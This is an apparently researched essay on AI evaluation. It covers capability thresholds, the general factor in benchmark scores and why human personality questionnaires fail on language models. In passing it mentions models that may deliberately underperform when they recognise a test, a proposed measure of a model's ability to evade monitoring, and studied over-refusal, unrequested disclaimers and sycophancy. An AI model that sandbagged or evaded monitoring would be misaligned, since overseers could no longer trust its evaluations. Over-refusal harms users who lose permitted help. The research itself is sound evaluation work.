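GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same text-prediction loss scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit based on loss alone would barely have distinguished GPT-4o from o3, or the three Sonnets from one another, and would have classed GPT-4.5 as more advanced than o3.

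Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that companies split up text and choose their data differently, which makes their losses hard to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so one can compare how fast their losses fall but not the losses themselves.

Kaplan wants companies to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability score would reflect the gains from reinforcement learning that the loss misses. But a company that agreed to stop at, say, 170 points would also have to agree on the benchmarks, because replacing some of them could move a model across the limit even if the model itself didn't change. This may soon matter. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, notes that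 his charts include three unreleased models, and that the latest, from November, scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released.

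## Is the factor behind benchmark scores a capability?

One general factor accounts for most of the differences between AI models on common benchmarks, and capability scales give each model a score on this factor. The factor may be a real capability that helps with every task. Or it may mostly reflect how large the models are, who trained them, or how the benchmarks score answers.

### Size as a common cause

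In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns during training). Larger models predict text better, and the improvement follows a smooth curve called a scaling law. If larger models are also better at logic puzzles and at spotting sarcasm, scores on the two tasks will correlate even if the skills have nothing else in common, just as children's shoe sizes and reading scores correlate because both rise with age.

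Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which earlier models had done no better than the average human. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size predicts. Model size therefore cannot be the only common cause. If it were, removing its effect would have eliminated the correlation, just as comparing only children of the same age should eliminate the correlation between shoe size and reading score. Some of the remaining correlation may come from the amount and quality of the training text, which the number of parameters does not reflect.

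To separate size from capability, Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model with two steps:

capability = w × log(size) + remainder

log odds of success = sum of (loading × capability) + error

The first step comes from scaling laws and the second from factor analysis. Each of the five capabilities has its own w. If w is 0.4, a model ten times as large as another will be 0.92 higher on that capability on average, but two models of the same size can still differ. Kearns compared this two-step approach with an ordinary five-factor model of the same log odds.

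| Model | Chi-square | RMSEA | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five factors, size ignored | 1,547 | 0.062 | 222,038 |
| Structured capabilities | 2,127 | 0.068 | 218,743 |

Kearns prefers the structured model for its lower AIC. But only the structured model includes each AI model's size, and because size is related to scores, including it makes the scores easier to predict whatever the factors represent. The chi-square is more informative. The structured model allows size to affect scores only through the five capabilities, and this restriction adds 580 to the chi-square for 14 extra degrees of freedom. If the restriction held exactly, the increase would be about 14. Size therefore seems to affect some subtasks in other ways too, although in a sample this large even small departures from the restriction increase the chi-square considerably.

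Kearns also reports that the dominant factor disappears in the structured model. In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounts for 72 percent of the shared variance, whereas the two largest factors in the structured model account for 41 and 36 percent. He concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size. But his own results suggest that the dominant factor broke up because the scores were converted to log odds, since the five-factor model that ignores size also has two large factors, with 41 and 37 percent.

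The thesis also tests predictions, using the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues (2024) as the main competitor. Ruan and colleagues take the first few principal components of benchmark scores as capabilities. They assume that each family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 3.1, converts computing power into capability at its own rate:

capability = t × log(computing power) + v

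where t and v are the same for the whole family. Kearns compared only their way of estimating capabilities. He left out one subtask at a time, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80 percent of results on the missing subtask to predict the strongest 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The difference between the first two is not significant (p = 0.637), and a single subtask, about sequences of events, accounts for 70 percent of it. Both did far better than size alone, which would be impossible if the estimated capabilities contained nothing but size.

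Model size and capability are compatible explanations. Older children read better, but a reading test still measures reading. The alternative to a general capability is that size improves many separate skills that have no capability in common.

Hardy and colleagues offer some evidence on this. They estimated how much scores rise with size and how much this effect varies, using the index

reliability = (average effect)² / ((average effect)² + variance of the effect)

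For raw benchmark scores the reliability was 0.53, which means that the effect of model size varied between contexts by almost as much as its average. If this variation is normally distributed, larger models would do worse in about one context in seven. For the general factor the reliability was 0.97, but this figure is not directly comparable with the first because it comes from an analysis that controls for who submitted a model and how they had tuned it. Once the general factor was separated out, model size had little effect on what was specific to each benchmark, except for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Model size therefore seems to affect mainly what the benchmarks have in common.

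### Thousands of relatives

Factor analysis treats its subjects as separate individuals, but the entries on the leaderboard descend from far fewer original models. Suppose that 4,000 entries form 40 families of 100, and that scores within a family correlate at 0.8. For estimating an average score, the entries are then worth only

4,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.8) ≈ 50

independent models. Relatives also share training data, which can create correlations. A company with good collections of both history books and program code will produce models that are good at history and at programming, even if neither skill helps the other. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and that the population changes quickly. A factor found in one year's models may therefore not describe the next year's.

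Hardy and colleagues divided the variance of the leaderboard scores among its sources. Differences in benchmark difficulty accounted for 43 percent, the submitter for 9, the network architecture for 4, and the type of tuning for 2. Most of the rest came from combinations of these or remained unexplained. A difficult benchmark lowers every model's score without changing their order, so it makes sense to set the 43 percent aside. The submitter then accounts for 15 percent of the remaining variance and the architecture for 7. The submitter's name is a proxy for choices of data and training methods that the leaderboard does not record.

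Developers also tune their models for particular benchmarks. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a computer can verify, such as a word limit. Models set up to follow instructions were 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, but 0.22 lower on the general factor and 1.03 lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. These comparisons between existing models do not prove that tuning caused the differences, but they suggest that a developer could raise a model's average score without improving its general capability.

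Flexible factor structures still fit well when Hardy and colleagues assigned the questions to benchmarks at random, so a benchmark's name does not fully describe what its questions have in common. Ranking the models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average gave a similar order overall (rank correlation 0.86), but only one of the models in the top 1 percent stayed there.

### Benchmarks that share a format

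Benchmarks may also correlate because they score answers in the same way. Campbell and Fiske's comparison of attributes and methods can detect this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and found that reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as they did with each other.

For reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), they also tested whether a shared concept or a shared answer format better predicts how strongly two benchmarks correlate. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers marked by another language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they grouped formats only by whether a language model marked the answers, the coefficient for a shared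 format rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

Reasoning and knowledge may still be different capabilities. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the general factor, and two distinct capabilities will correlate strongly if the same developments improve both. To tell them apart, researchers need models that are good at one and poor at the other.

The comparison casts more doubt on some individual benchmarks. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes two people, Maria and John, who go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies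 publish for a new model.

A general factor does not appear in every set of benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance and fitted very poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Three factors explained 77 percent and fitted well. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so they did better on some benchmarks and worse on another. The lack of a general factor here makes it less likely that the one in capability benchmarks is just a by-product of testing language models.

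### What it means to be able to do something

Even if the factor does not come from size, family or format, one still has to say what a capability is. Many benchmarks lack a widely accepted definition of what they measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 78.2 percent defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 percent of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Of all the benchmarks, 53.4 percent came with some evidence of validity, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages are approximate, since reviewers who judged the same paper agreed only moderately.

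Researchers also define capability in different ways. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a model as able to solve a problem if its probability of success is above a chosen threshold. The right threshold depends on the task. A model that succeeds in 30 percent of attempts has a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A 30 percent success rate is therefore enough for finding a flaw in a program, where one can check each attempt, but not for paying an invoice.

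*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across similar conditions. Under this definition, a single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, since the failure may come from ambiguous wording. But if a capability is a pattern in the scores, it cannot also cause them.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent. Their definition separates competence from performance. Someone who can recognise forged vases may fail to do so in a badly lit room without losing the ability. Similarly, a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another that asks it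 to reason step by step, although its parameters have not changed.

Harding and Sharadin think it is too generous to say that a model can do whatever some prompt gets it to do reliably. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will answer correctly without adding the numbers. The same problem arises when a model has seen the test questions during training. If it has memorised a share c of the answers and solves the other questions with probability p, its expected score is c + (1 − c)p. With c = 0.3 and p = 0.5, that is 65 percent instead of 50. On Ho and colleagues' scale, for a benchmark with a slope of 1, this raises the estimated capability by 0.62, more than the best models gained in a year.

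Scores can also be too low. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 models to write and check proofs in simple formal languages. Leading models often had a sound plan for a proof but made mistakes in carrying it out, and a marker who only passes or fails the whole proof would miss the plan. Models also often wrote steps that they rejected when shown them in isolation. One could cite the written steps as evidence that these models cannot recognise an invalid step, and the rejections as evidence that they can. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a test may also deliberately do worse than it could.

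In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) prefer not to infer anything behind the scores. They object to treating intelligence as a real property of a model and recommend measuring generality, which they first define as average performance over the tasks that matter. This is close to instrumentalism about psychological factors and has the same weakness, because the average gives no reason to expect a model to do well on a task outside the set.

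They also note that two models with the same average can fail on quite different tasks, so they propose a second measure, based on how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty. The narrower the spread, the more general the model. But by their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 4 is less general than one that solves everything up to difficulty 2, which is surely the wrong order for a measure of progress.

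### Starting from what a task demands

Factor analysis places models relative to each other, so the scale may change when new models join the sample. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead uses written rubrics to rate how much of each general capability a question demands. A question about drug interactions might demand a lot of specialised knowledge but little reasoning. If a model fails such questions but solves hard logic puzzles, the ratings suggest that it lacks specialised knowledge. A model's ability levels on these scales do not depend on which other models are tested, and they remain usable when a benchmark becomes too easy.

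The ratings can also show that a benchmark requires things it was not meant to measure. The paper uses them to train an assessor, a program that predicts whether a given model will answer a given question correctly. It reports high predictive power even for tasks and benchmarks the assessor had not seen. This is a harder test than fitting known scores, but it does not show that the rubrics describe capabilities inside the model, since a rating could predict failure only because it correlates with something else that makes a question hard. A rubric also does not guarantee that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

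If a task demands several capabilities, one also has to decide how they combine. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives each AI system a profile on eight dimensions, with an uncertainty for each. It compares models in which a strength can make up for a weakness with models in which the weakest capability largely determines the result. In simulations, the average error in estimating one capability that all the tasks used was 0.42 when strengths could compensate and 0.26 when the weakest capability mattered most. Presumably a failure is better evidence about a particular capability when no other capability can make up for it.

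### Looking inside the model

Researchers can look directly for a cause of an AI model's scores by copying the model, changing one part of the copy and comparing the two, which nobody can do with a person. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a test of capability might require a model both to answer a question correctly and to represent certain properties of the question internally.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues did something like this with the board game Othello. They trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules, and it learned to suggest legal moves. They could use the model's internal activity to work out which pieces were on which squares. When they changed this activity to represent a different position, the model suggested moves that were legal in the new position. The model's internal representation of the board therefore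 helped produce its moves.

Larger models are harder to analyze, but Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One pathway approximates the sum, and another determines its last digit, 5. Some of the same components were active when the model calculated the publication year of a journal volume from its number. Such a component is a real common cause of success on two different tasks, but it is very narrow, so it resembles one of Thomson's many elements much more than it resembles g.

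Researchers can also experiment by retraining one of two identical copies of a model with extra practice in mathematics. They can then attribute a reliable difference in programming to the practice. Improvement on every benchmark in proportion to its loading on the factor would suggest that the practice had raised a general capability, while improvement only on similar problems would suggest a narrower skill. Kearns calls for interventional studies because leaderboard scores alone cannot establish what causes what.

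Researchers are still far from a complete account of how a large model works. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each analysis covered a single prompt. They also had to study a simplified substitute for the model, which does not capture everything the original does.

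## Do human questionnaires find traits in language models?

A language model asked how far it agrees with "I like to go to parties" will give a number from 1 to 5. Adding up its answers to such items produces an extraversion score, just as it would for a person. This is a sharp test of inferring attributes from manifestations, because the model gives answers even though the attribute may be absent or quite unlike the human one. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare such a score to the reading of a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may show a number even though a zero would not mean that the robot had died.

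### What has to match

Comparing people with language models requires measurement invariance, just as comparing men with women does. The probability of an answer x must depend only on the attribute F, not on the group:

P(x | F, group) = P(x | F)

With an intercept c added, the factor model is x = c + λF + e. The structure (which items load on which factors), the loadings and the intercepts must all match. In the strictest version, the error variances must match too.

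Suppose an item about starting conversations has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8 in people. If its loading in language models is only 0.2, a gap of 0.4 points between two answers corresponds to half a standard deviation of extraversion between two people, but two standard deviations between two language models. If the loadings match but the intercept in language models is 3.4, a language model of average extraversion will answer like a person half a standard deviation above average. If the factor structure differs, people and language models have no common factor on which to compare them.

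Invariance can also fail between language models, which matters for benchmarks. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Extra training on law could therefore raise a model's average considerably, but it would be absurd to conclude that the model had become more generally intelligent.

### Agreeing with opposites

An early study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people who had taken a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. It measured how much a respondent agreed with items regardless of their content. A consistent person scores about 0, and someone who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 percent of people, and the other two scored about 1.5. They often agreed both that they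 were extraverted and that they were introverted.

The researchers then had each language model answer another Big Five questionnaire as 100 fictional characters. None of the three models reproduced the five groups of items found in people, so testing for equal loadings or intercepts was pointless. This failure was not apparent from Cronbach's alpha. For Llama 2, alpha averaged 0.94 when earlier answers stayed visible, compared with 0.87 in people, even though one-factor models of each trait fitted badly (average RMSEA 0.65). GPT-4's answers differed less clearly from people's, since one-factor models fitted both about equally badly (RMSEA 0.13 for each).

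Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave two questionnaires to 365 people and, about 400 times each, to three versions of GPT. One covered six broad personality traits, and the other covered "dark" traits such as sadism. The expected six-factor model fitted the human answers only moderately (RMSEA of 0.07). For GPT-3.5, it produced impossible correlations, above 1, between factors, and for GPT-4 the software found no solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out a factor analysis.

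GPT-3.5 scored higher on sadism than people did on average, but its score did not reflect what the questionnaire measures in humans. Runs with higher sadism scores also tended to have higher scores for honesty and humility (a correlation of 0.40, compared with −0.33 in people).

The missing factors are weaker evidence than they seem. Repeated answers from one language model differ mainly because it picks words partly at random. A person who filled in the same questionnaire 400 times would probably not reproduce the factor structure found across people either. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether to treat a language model as a population or as an individual. Several studies from 2026 avoid part of this problem by testing many language models and treating each as a single respondent.

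### A preference for one end of the scale

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 language models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. About half the items for each trait are worded in the opposite direction. "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, for example, and "I keep my cool" counts against it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the expected answers are

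worded towards the trait: θ + b

worded against the trait: 6 − θ + b

where θ is the respondent's level of the trait and b is a bias towards one end of the scale. If a language model averages 4.2 on the first kind of item and 3.8 on the second, then θ is 3.2 and b is 1. It is barely more neurotic than the midpoint of the scale, but strongly inclined to choose high numbers.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on items describing it should have low averages on items describing its opposite. People showed this pattern, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits, but in language models the correlations ran from +0.61 to +0.81. Excluding random noise, bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between language models and 9 to 16 percent of those between people. The bias was not simply a habit of agreeing, because some language models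 leaned towards the low end of the scale. The ten proprietary models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, were less biased than the open models, but each still had a less stable profile than the average person.

Such a bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Suppose the trait has a variance of 0.15, the bias 0.85 and the noise on each item 1. If all ten items of a scale point the same way, any two of them correlate at 0.5, and alpha is 0.91. If five items point one way and five the other, the researcher reverses the scores of one set before adding up, and the bias largely cancels out. With the same respondents, the average correlation then falls to 0.03 and alpha to 0.22.

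Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 scales and tasks. The more evenly an instrument balanced the two kinds of item, the lower the average correlation between its items. This relation was stronger in language models (−0.95) than in people (−0.41). Alpha in language models was between 0.85 and 0.96 on scales with few or no opposite items, but around zero or negative on balanced scales.

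These figures describe differences between language models, so they would not reveal a trait that all the models shared. If every developer had trained its models to be equally calm, calmness would contribute nothing to the differences. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Model Psychometrics* that recent language models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. In Meyer and colleagues' sample, however, the estimated trait levels were close to the midpoint. That sample consisted largely of small open models, so it is a limited guide to the most capable ones.

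### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

The models' answers have a structure, even if it is not the one found in people's answers. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy to religion. They calculated one score per questionnaire for each model, with item weights derived from the models' answers rather than the human scoring key. The first principal component of these scores accounted for 47.1 percent of their variance, and the second for 12.0 percent. If the 45 scores had been unrelated, the first component would have accounted for only about 8 percent in a sample of 50 models.

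This component is called the Pinocchio dimension because it partly reflects how readily a language model claims to have inner experiences. Three psychology students, who did not know the hypothesis, rated what each of 300 items was about. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, while socially desirable items tended to correlate negatively. Both relations remained when the analysis included four other properties. When asked to answer as a typical human, language models disagreed less on many items. A score based on those items correlated with the component at 0.86.

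This interpretation is incomplete. The six rated properties explained only 22 percent of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component. They also cannot reveal a bias that affects every item equally, and the component may partly consist of such a bias. GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.3, the lowest of all, while the ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 1.4, so the dimension is not simply a company's style. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that developers train language models to be agreeable but not to present themselves as human, though such large differences within one company make a deliberate policy less likely. A language model with a high score endorses statements about experience, but the score does not show that it has any experience.

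### A questionnaire written for language models

Human questionnaires may cover the wrong topics for language models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behaviour in which language models are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five language models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis of the 240 items in agree–disagree form gave five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 items that fitted them best.

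The five scales were excellent by the usual internal checks. Alpha was at least 0.93, and factors from the first 15 rounds closely matched those from the last 15. But both sets of rounds used the same 25 language models, so the match shows that their answers were stable, not that other models would have the same factors. The overall fit was mixed. The RMSEA was 0.072, but the CFI was only 0.646 on an index that usually has a maximum of 1.

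To find out whether the answers predicted behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them. Three of the 25 language models together rated all 2,500, though none rated responses from models made by its own developer.

| Scale | Alpha | Questionnaire with human ratings | Human ratings with AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
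| Deference | 0.97 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | 0.94 | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The human ratings were most reliable for guardedness, so that result is the most informative. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Even the verbosity score, which did best, hardly predicted how many words a language model wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

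With only 25 language models, each correlation is uncertain, and a moderate relation on a single scale remains possible. The average correlation is more precise, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Unreliable ratings cannot explain the gap, since correlations of 0.55 or more would still have been possible despite the unreliability.

The responsiveness score correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who used only AI judges would have concluded that the scale was valid.

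### When the answers do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly even in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20. They instead asked 11 language models about specific intentions, such as whether the model meant to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. They then tested each model under 54 combinations of settings and instructions and correlated its stated attitudes or intentions with its behaviour.

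| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to others' opinions) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, stated attitudes and intentions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour, leaving out the implicit bias task, which is similar to what studies of people find. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing in the same tests. But in a shared conversation, the language model can read its earlier answers before it acts. For sycophancy, the relation disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations, so the questionnaire had probably influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Only two of the 11 language models kept a clearly positive relation overall. For implicit bias, the relation was stable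 but reversed, with stronger stated intentions to avoid bias going with more stereotyped answers.

The best evidence for measurable personality in language models comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025), which tested 18 models. Some of them produced reliable and valid scores under particular prompts, especially the larger ones trained to follow instructions. According to Contreras, trait scores from the largest of these correlated with established benchmarks at about 0.80 to 0.90. The researchers could also shape a model's personality through prompts, and the text it then wrote changed as expected.

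This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the researchers changed the character that the language model was told to play and saw the effects in both the questionnaire and other writing. But an actor playing an extravert will also answer a questionnaire as an extravert and speak like one on stage, and the questionnaire then measures the role quite well, not the actor's own personality. Kocielnik and colleagues also assigned characters, which made the questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations but did not restore their relation to behaviour.

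Some newer language models can reproduce the structure of human answers when they imitate real people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's answers to Big Five questions with those of language models given information about those people. Gemma 4 31B matched the human grouping of items in seven comparisons with different background information. Qwen 3.5 Plus failed in one and needed items removed in most of the others. Such a match satisfies only the first step of measurement invariance. It may also come from knowledge of how people talk about themselves, since the wording of items alone predicts much of how human answers correlate.

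### No traits, or different ones?

These results could mean either that language models have no stable traits of this kind, because their output depends by design on context, or that they have traits that human questionnaires were not made to measure. Meyer and colleagues leave the question open and warn against concluding too early that language models have no dispositions at all.

In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues call on researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop AI-specific ones. They suggest that anxiety may not be a meaningful trait for a language model, and that language models may differ from one another on dimensions that don't apply to people. AI-specific tests would need a defined population of language models, which is hard to specify because many derive from a few originals and new ones appear quickly. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de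 Valois-Franklin (2026) propose attributes such as suggestibility and calibration (how well a language model's confidence matches its accuracy), which researchers can measure without deciding whether the model has a mind.

Contreras's results support the second reading, but they do not suggest that better questions will be enough. People and AI judges broadly agreed about how the language models behaved, so there are differences to measure. Yet a questionnaire written specifically for language models mostly failed to detect them. A test of suggestibility should therefore record how often a language model gives in when a confident user is wrong, instead of asking the model whether it tends to give in.

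Tests of behaviour need the same balance as questionnaires. In Meyer and colleagues' study, the bias was larger on measures of risk preference than on the personality questionnaire, and it affected choices between gambles as well as ratings. If option B is always the riskier gamble, a language model that tends to choose the letter B regardless of content will appear to be risk-seeking.
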